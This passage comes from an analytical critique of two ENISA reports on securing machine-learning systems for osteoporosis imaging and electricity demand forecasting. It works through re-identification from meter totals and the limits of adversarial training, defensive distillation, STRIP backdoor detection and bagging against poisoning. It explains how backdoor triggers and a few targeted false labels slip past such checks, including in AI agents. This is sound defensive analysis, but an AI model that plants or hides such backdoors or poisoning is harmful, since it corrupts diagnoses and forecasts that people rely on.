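The gap matters because a daily total does not show when people use electricity. A demand of 1,000 MWh a day averages about 42 MWh an hour, but the supplier may need 60 MWh an hour in the early evening and 25 at night. The supplier could estimate the pattern from customers who consent to share their data, but they may differ from the rest. For instance, people who are out all day may be less willing to share data that shows this.

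Another option would be to measure the electricity that flows through each substation every hour, which gives the neighbourhood's total without any household data. This option also weakens ENISA's argument that the supplier has a legitimate interest in daily household readings because forecasting demand would be "impossible" without them. Household readings may still help explain why demand changes, but the supplier would have to show that this benefit justifies collecting them.

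### Are the summed data anonymous?

ENISA states that the totals leaving the concentrator are anonymous because nobody can recover an individual's consumption from them. It cites guidelines from the European data protection authorities, under which data are anonymous only if nobody can single out a person, link records about the same person or infer information about someone. Whether a total meets these criteria depends on how many households it covers and what other totals exist.

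If a total covers only two households, either can subtract its own consumption to learn the other's. Individual households are harder to detect in larger groups. Suppose each household uses 10 kWh a day on average, with a typical daily variation of 4 kWh, and that households vary independently. A family that goes away for a week lowers the group's weekly total by 70 kWh. For N households, that total normally varies by 4 × √(7 × N) kWh. This is about 21 kWh for four households, so the absence stands out, but about 106 kWh for 100 households, so the absence is lost in the normal variation.

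ENISA recognises part of this problem. It says the supplier collects data only in areas with many households, because a meter's location could identify people in thinly populated areas. But ENISA sets no minimum number of households per concentrator, and leaving out rural areas would make a national forecast less complete.

Group size offers no protection when somebody can compare two totals for the same day. Suppose a concentrator serves 50 households, 49 of which have agreed to hourly readings. If the supplier stores hourly totals for those 49 and a daily total for all 50, anyone with access to both can subtract:

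520 kWh (all 50) − 505 kWh (the 49 that agreed) = 15 kWh

The result is the daily consumption of the one household that refused. Repeating the calculation over a month would show when its members were away. The supplier could prevent this by publishing and storing only one set of totals, or by requiring that any two groups differ by a minimum number of households.

ENISA says that the concentrator deletes individual readings after summing them, but also that the supplier collects daily readings so that customers can look up their consumption history. To offer that service, the supplier must keep household records somewhere. Those records are personal data even if the totals used for forecasting are not, and a thief who stole most of them could use the totals to work out some of the rest.

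### The two threat lists compared

All ten threats in the electricity report also appear in ENISA's imaging report, which adds evasion, inaccurate data and a training model that is biased or unsuited to its task. Omitting the last two from the electricity report is as puzzling as omitting evasion. ENISA requires the electricity supplier to keep personal data accurate and to show that its training model is relevant and free from bias, but does not list failure to do either as a threat. A faulty meter or a model trained on unrepresentative households could distort the forecast even without an attacker.

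The threats common to both cases often take different forms. In the medical imaging case, a radiologist poisons the data by mislabelling images. Nobody labels data by hand in the electricity system, so poisoning happens through the meters or the data store. Unfair processing means worse diagnoses for one group of patients in the imaging case and altered bills in the electricity case.

ENISA's severity ratings for the resulting harms are as follows. A dash means that the report does not list the harm.

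| Harm | Imaging | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent physical injury | High | – |
| Disruption of electricity production | – | High |
| Damage to reputation | High | High |
| Lawsuit | High | – |
| Changed electricity bills | – | High |
| Loss of a loan, job or similar opportunity | High | – |
| Burglary, divorce or job loss | – | High |
| Phishing and targeted advertising | High | Moderate |
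| Feeling of invaded privacy | Moderate | Moderate |
| Feeling of infringed rights | Moderate | – |
| Loss of control over personal data | – | Moderate |

Only three harms appear in both reports, and phishing is the only one whose rating changes. ENISA does not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a fraudulent message is more convincing and more distressing if it mentions the recipient's illness. A national supplier holds data on far more people than a medical practice, but ENISA's scale for individuals measures how badly each person suffers, not how many people are affected.

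Neither report rates any harm as critical, which is hard to reconcile with ENISA's own definitions. For individuals, critical harm includes irreparable consequences, which would cover a permanent injury. For organisations, it includes being unable to carry out all or part of the business, with possible serious effects on people's safety. A long national power cut would fit that definition. The human check that ENISA relies on in both reports makes such harm less likely but doesn't reduce its severity.

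## The recommended controls and what they cost

ENISA recommends 29 controls for the radiology practice and 23 for the electricity supplier.

| Scenario | Cybersecurity | Privacy | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 9 | 13 | 7 | 29 |
| Electricity | 7 | 9 | 7 | 23 |

The labels are a rough guide. Keeping logs counts as a privacy control for the practice but as both a cybersecurity and a privacy control for the supplier, although the instructions are almost identical.

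About 21 controls appear in both reports, often in the same words, but some of the matches are loose. For example, the medical practice replaces names with codes, while the electricity supplier sums readings. "A more resilient model design" also means a different technique in each case.

Two controls are specific to the grid. Customers must actively agree to hourly or half-hourly readings, and the supplier must store their choice securely and stop using the detailed readings if they withdraw consent. The supplier must also check its outside data by auditing providers of open data once a year and comparing several sources. Comparing sources is more practical, because a national weather service that gives its data away has little reason to accept an audit.

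The eight controls specific to imaging include adversarial examples, reliable labelling, bias checks and review by an ethics committee and external auditors. ENISA suggests that other practices try the model on their own images, which would show whether it works only with one practice's scanner and patients.

ENISA lists several techniques for the bias checks without choosing between them. Classification parity means equal error rates for each group, calibration means that a probability of 0.7 is equally trustworthy in each group, and anti-classification means not using a characteristic such as sex. The practice cannot simply apply all three, because the model uses sex as an input, which anti-classification rules out, and an imperfect model generally can't have both equal error rates and calibration when a disease is more common in one group.

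Each report also lists a weakness that no control covers. In the imaging report, it is the use of unsafe data or models, for instance through transfer learning (adapting a model that someone else has trained). The osteoporosis tool depends on such a model. The electricity report does include a control for this weakness, although no model is downloaded in that case, but it has no control for bias in the data or the model.

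### Ordinary security and data protection

Most of the controls would suit any organisation that holds sensitive data. Employees can access only the systems their jobs require, and staff who handle personal data log in with a second factor as well as a password. Devices sign their log entries with a private key, so that later changes can be detected. The cloud provider answers a security questionnaire, which the practice attaches to the contract and reviews every year.

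There are so many smart meters that ENISA expects administrators to share one generic account, with its password kept behind a protected gateway. This conflicts with the high traceability rating because the supplier can attribute an action to a person only if the gateway records who used the account and when.

The controls that apply only to machine learning need closer examination, because their value depends on experimental results that ENISA mostly does not discuss.

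| Control | Scenario | Threat | Cost ENISA states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Imaging | Evasion | None |
| Defensive distillation | Imaging | Evasion | None |
| STRIP | Both | Poisoning | None |
| Bagging | Electricity | Poisoning | Some accuracy |
| Larger training set | Both | Poisoning | Privacy (imaging), some accuracy (electricity) |

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the software attacks the model while the model is learning. At each step it takes a training image, searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The quantity it minimises is:

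α × error on the original image + (1 − α) × error on the altered image

With α = 0, the model trains only on altered images. Its answers then stay stable when an image changes slightly, but this training offers no protection against larger changes, such as a convincing fake fracture or tumour.

ENISA states that this control affects neither performance nor privacy, but the evidence contradicts both claims. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared two models that sort everyday photographs into ten categories. The ordinary model classified 95% of new images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 87%. The loss on X-rays could be smaller or larger. If recall fell by the same eight percentage points, the practice would miss 80 more of every 1,000 patients with osteoporosis, in return for protection against an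 attack that may never happen.

The privacy cost comes from membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model usually does better on images it has trained on, and adversarial training widens the difference. The ordinary model was right on 100% of its training images and the adversarially trained one on 99%. Suppose an attacker has an equal mix of training images and new ones, and guesses that every correctly classified image came from the training set. The share of right guesses is:

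- ordinary model: (100% + 5%) / 2 = 52.5%
- adversarially trained model: (99% + 13%) / 2 = 56%

Blind guessing would give 50%, so the attacker's advantage rises from 2.5 to 6 points. Song and colleagues tested six defences against evasion with better attacks and found that all six increased the risk. The attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on a set of face photographs, up to 3.5 times on the everyday photographs and up to twice as large on pictures of clothing.

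The risk this poses to individuals is less clear. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) argues that the attacks used in such studies are a poor measure of the risk to any one record. In the osteoporosis scenario, the attacker would also need access to the model's answers and the patient's X-ray, which already reveals a good deal. The leak would matter more if the practice shared its model with other hospitals.

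### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two models in turn. The first learns from the radiologists' labels, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both divide their scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In daily use, the second model uses a temperature of 1.

Suppose the temperature in training is 20 and the model learns to give an X-ray a 0.73 probability of osteoporosis. As in the earlier evasion example, that probability requires a gap of 1 between the two scores. Training divides the scores by 20, so the gap before division must be 20. In daily use the model does not divide the scores, and the probability becomes 0.999999998. Changing a few pixels barely moves a probability so close to 1, so an attacker who watches it cannot tell which changes help.

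Distillation only appears to protect the model, because altering an image still changes the scores. If distillation multiplies both the gap and the effect of each pixel by 20, the altered image from the earlier example moves the gap from +20 to −20 instead of from +1 to −1. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that attacks that work on the scores defeat distilled models. ENISA recommended distillation six years later without mentioning this.

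Distillation would also make the tool worse. Radiologists are supposed to see a useful probability, but a distilled model would show them near-certainty for almost every patient, which could strengthen automation bias. ENISA also recommends that data scientists investigate when a patient's X-rays produce several low probabilities, and a distilled model would rarely trigger that check. The practice should leave distillation out.

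### STRIP and hidden triggers

STRIP detects backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used the strength of the trigger to expose it:

1. Copy the incoming image and blend each copy with a different clean image.
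2. Run the blended images through the model and calculate the entropy of each prediction, a measure of uncertainty.
3. Average the results and flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the model's probability for each possible answer. With two answers, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the maximum of 1 bit, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08. Blending normally raises the entropy. If it stays low whatever is mixed in, something in the image is probably forcing the answer.

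Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of clean images. STRIP then caught every triggered image in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the fifth. With ten blended copies, the check added about 6 milliseconds per image.

These results do not carry over to the threat in the imaging report, a radiologist who mislabels X-rays. A false label adds no trigger to the image, so STRIP has nothing to detect. STRIP might still work in an extreme case. If a radiologist labelled almost every man as healthy, the model could learn to answer "normal" for men regardless of the X-ray, and blending would not change the answer. But testing the model separately on men and women, with labels from someone else, would be a simpler way to reveal the fault.

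The timing is also wrong. ENISA wants the practice to run the test before the model goes into use, but STRIP checks incoming images and can detect a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. An attacker has no reason to supply such an image before launch.

A better use would be to check X-rays in daily operation in case the downloaded network has a backdoor. This would still be difficult with a model that has only two answers, because half of the clean images mixed with the X-ray would have the same label as it, so the model might stay confident even without a trigger.

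Later studies also show that STRIP depends heavily on the type of trigger:

- *STEP* (2026) tested it on models that recognise speakers' voices. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it scored almost 100% for simple triggers and about 76% for the hardest.
- *IDEA* (2026) adapted it to AI agents that operate computer screens. It caught 94% of inputs with one kind of trigger and at most 17% with the others.
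- *Like Oil and Water* (2025) applied it to models trained to work equally well for different groups. No threshold separated triggered images from clean ones, probably because this training makes models less confident about everything.

The last result suggests that a practice that followed the advice on bias could make its poisoning check useless, a trade-off ENISA does not mention.

### STRIP on the electricity grid

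For the supplier, ENISA adapts the test to the neural network that forecasts renewable output. Data scientists replace a week of summer weather data with winter data and see how much the forecasts change. If the forecasts hardly change, the model may be poisoned.

The meter malware in the same report poisons a different model, which forecasts demand. The confusion between the two models may come from one sentence in which ENISA describes the neural network's output as consumers' consumption.

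The test would be weak even on the right model. STRIP measures a model's uncertainty among a fixed set of answers, but a forecast is a number. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images but still relies on predicted classes. ENISA uses the variance of the forecasts instead, but a poisoned model's forecasts can vary as much as a healthy one's. If a healthy model forecasts 500 MWh with summer weather and 300 MWh with winter weather, the difference is 200 MWh. A model that poisoning has made 5% too high forecasts 525 and 315 MWh, a difference of 210 MWh, and easily passes the test.

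*When the World Lies* (2026) offers the nearest working equivalent, a check for whether a control system's actions stay suspiciously constant when its camera images change. The check scored perfectly on a visible patch but only 0.72 on a trigger spread across the image, where guessing would score 0.5. This check, too, looks for triggers, which the meter malware does not use.

### Finding false labels

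ENISA also recommends countering label poisoning by choosing radiologists with an excellent record and giving them enough time. This reduces honest mistakes but does little against the attacker in the scenario, a radiologist the practice already trusts.

The practice also cannot rely on its defence against evasion to protect it from false labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that conventional adversarial training does not protect against them adequately. False labels are hard to detect because the images are unchanged. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that unusual test errors may reveal them, but only after the organisation has paid for the training.

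The chest X-ray experiment showed that overall accuracy can hide an attack on one group, and such an attack may need very few false labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an experiment on recognising vehicles by sound, changing 48 labels (0.5% of the training data) from "truck" to "car" made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. This is possible because getting every case in a group wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most that group's share of the test data. If men with osteoporosis make up 2% of the test X-rays, missing all of them lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points.

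A second opinion on the labels would help more. ENISA says in its section on data protection that other practitioners should verify the labels, but it leaves this out of the control. Double-reading every image would use up the radiologists' time that the tool is meant to save, but checking a random sample would take less. If 5% of the labels are false, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If 0.5% are false, the chance is only 39%, so the practice would need to check more images from small or vulnerable groups. Honest radiologists can also disagree, so one mismatch would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

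### Bagging and larger training sets

Bagging trains several models on different selections of the data and combines their forecasts. The standard method draws each selection at random from the whole dataset, which would spread poisoned readings across all the models. ENISA suggests training each model on a different year, so that a short attack affects only one model.

Suppose actual demand will be 1,000 MWh and poisoning makes one of five models forecast 20% too much:

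| | Forecasts (MWh) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 990, 995, 1,000, 1,005, 1,010 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One model poisoned | 990, 995, 1,005, 1,010, 1,200 | 1,040 | 1,005 |
| Three models poisoned | 990, 1,010, 1,200, 1,200, 1,200 | 1,120 | 1,200 |

The mean shifts by 4%, and the median, the middle value, by only 0.5%. ENISA doesn't specify how to combine the models, but the median is safer as long as most of them are unpoisoned. Once three of the five are poisoned, the median fails and does worse than the mean. Malware that stayed in the meters for years could cause this. ENISA also describes an attacker who gains access to the central data store, and who could alter every year's data in a single day.

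Bagging also doesn't protect against false readings in daily use. All five models take recent consumption as an input, so inflated readings would raise every forecast.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) offers some indirect support for bagging. Changing 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits lowered a simple linear model's accuracy by about seven points, but lowered that of a random forest, which normally uses bagging to combine many decision trees, by less than one. The two models differ in other ways too, so bagging may explain only part of the difference, and the result may not carry over from recognising digits to forecasting demand.

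ENISA acknowledges that models trained on data from earlier years may be less accurate. The demand model starts from recent consumption, so it should adjust to gradual growth. Changes in the daily pattern, such as many households starting to charge cars in the evening, are more likely to cause errors.

A larger training set dilutes false labels as long as their number stays the same. If 500 of 5,000 labels are false, the share is 10%, and with 20,000 labels it falls to 2.5%. But a malicious radiologist who labels a quarter of the images will also label a quarter of the additional ones. The vehicle experiment also shows that 0.5% can be enough when the attacker targets one group.

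### The trade-offs ENISA states

ENISA accepts that collecting more X-rays gives a thief more personal data to steal. It asks the practice to train on several years of images but also suggests deleting training data after two years, and it does not reconcile these controls. ENISA sees no added privacy risk in the electricity supplier keeping a longer history because it treats the stored totals as anonymous, but they are anonymous only if each total covers enough households.

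Removing names protects people but makes it harder for investigators to reconstruct a breach. ENISA says this explicitly about the supplier. For the practice, it says under one control that replacing names with codes does not affect security, but under another that doing so may slow an investigation.

Keeping the model secret makes attacks harder to plan but conflicts with an organisation's duty to tell people how it uses their data. ENISA proposes publishing a separate document saying that the model does not directly use their data. This is roughly true for electricity customers, because the model receives totals, but it is false for patients, because the model receives their X-ray, age, sex and BMI. A medical practice that followed this advice would mislead its patients and probably breach the transparency principle that the document is supposed to satisfy.

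Software updates close security holes but can take a system offline for hours or make it malfunction. ENISA considers the downtime tolerable because this system has a low need for availability, and is more concerned about wrong diagnoses after a faulty update. The medical practice could reduce that risk by running the same set of X-rays through the system before and after each update and comparing the results.

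Strict access rules can also lock out staff who need to fix a fault, and logs contain personal data about employees. ENISA gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

### Nowhere to start

Neither report ranks the controls, estimates what they would cost or measures how much they reduce a threat. The missing likelihood ratings also make the controls harder to rank. ENISA counts both a single doctor and a public hospital as a medical practice and recommends the same 29 controls to both. These include a team that monitors logs for anomalies and an in-house system for issuing digital certificates, which a hospital might already have and a single doctor could hardly afford.

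ENISA's reply that every organisation must adapt the analysis is reasonable for costs and priorities, which depend on the organisation's size and existing security. It is a weaker defence for the machine learning controls. By 2023, researchers had shown that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and privacy, that distillation fails as a defence, and that STRIP has limits. These findings would have been useful to any reader.

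Both reports also contain text left over from other scenarios. In the imaging report, ENISA tells the medical practice to make sure its "energy consumption anticipation data processing" complies with the GDPR. A table in the electricity report refers to attacks on a "home assistant", which appears in neither scenario. These slips are harmless in themselves, but they suggest that ENISA worked from a shared template and did not adapt every passage. The false assurance to patients, which appears in almost the same words in both reports, is probably a more serious result of this reuse.
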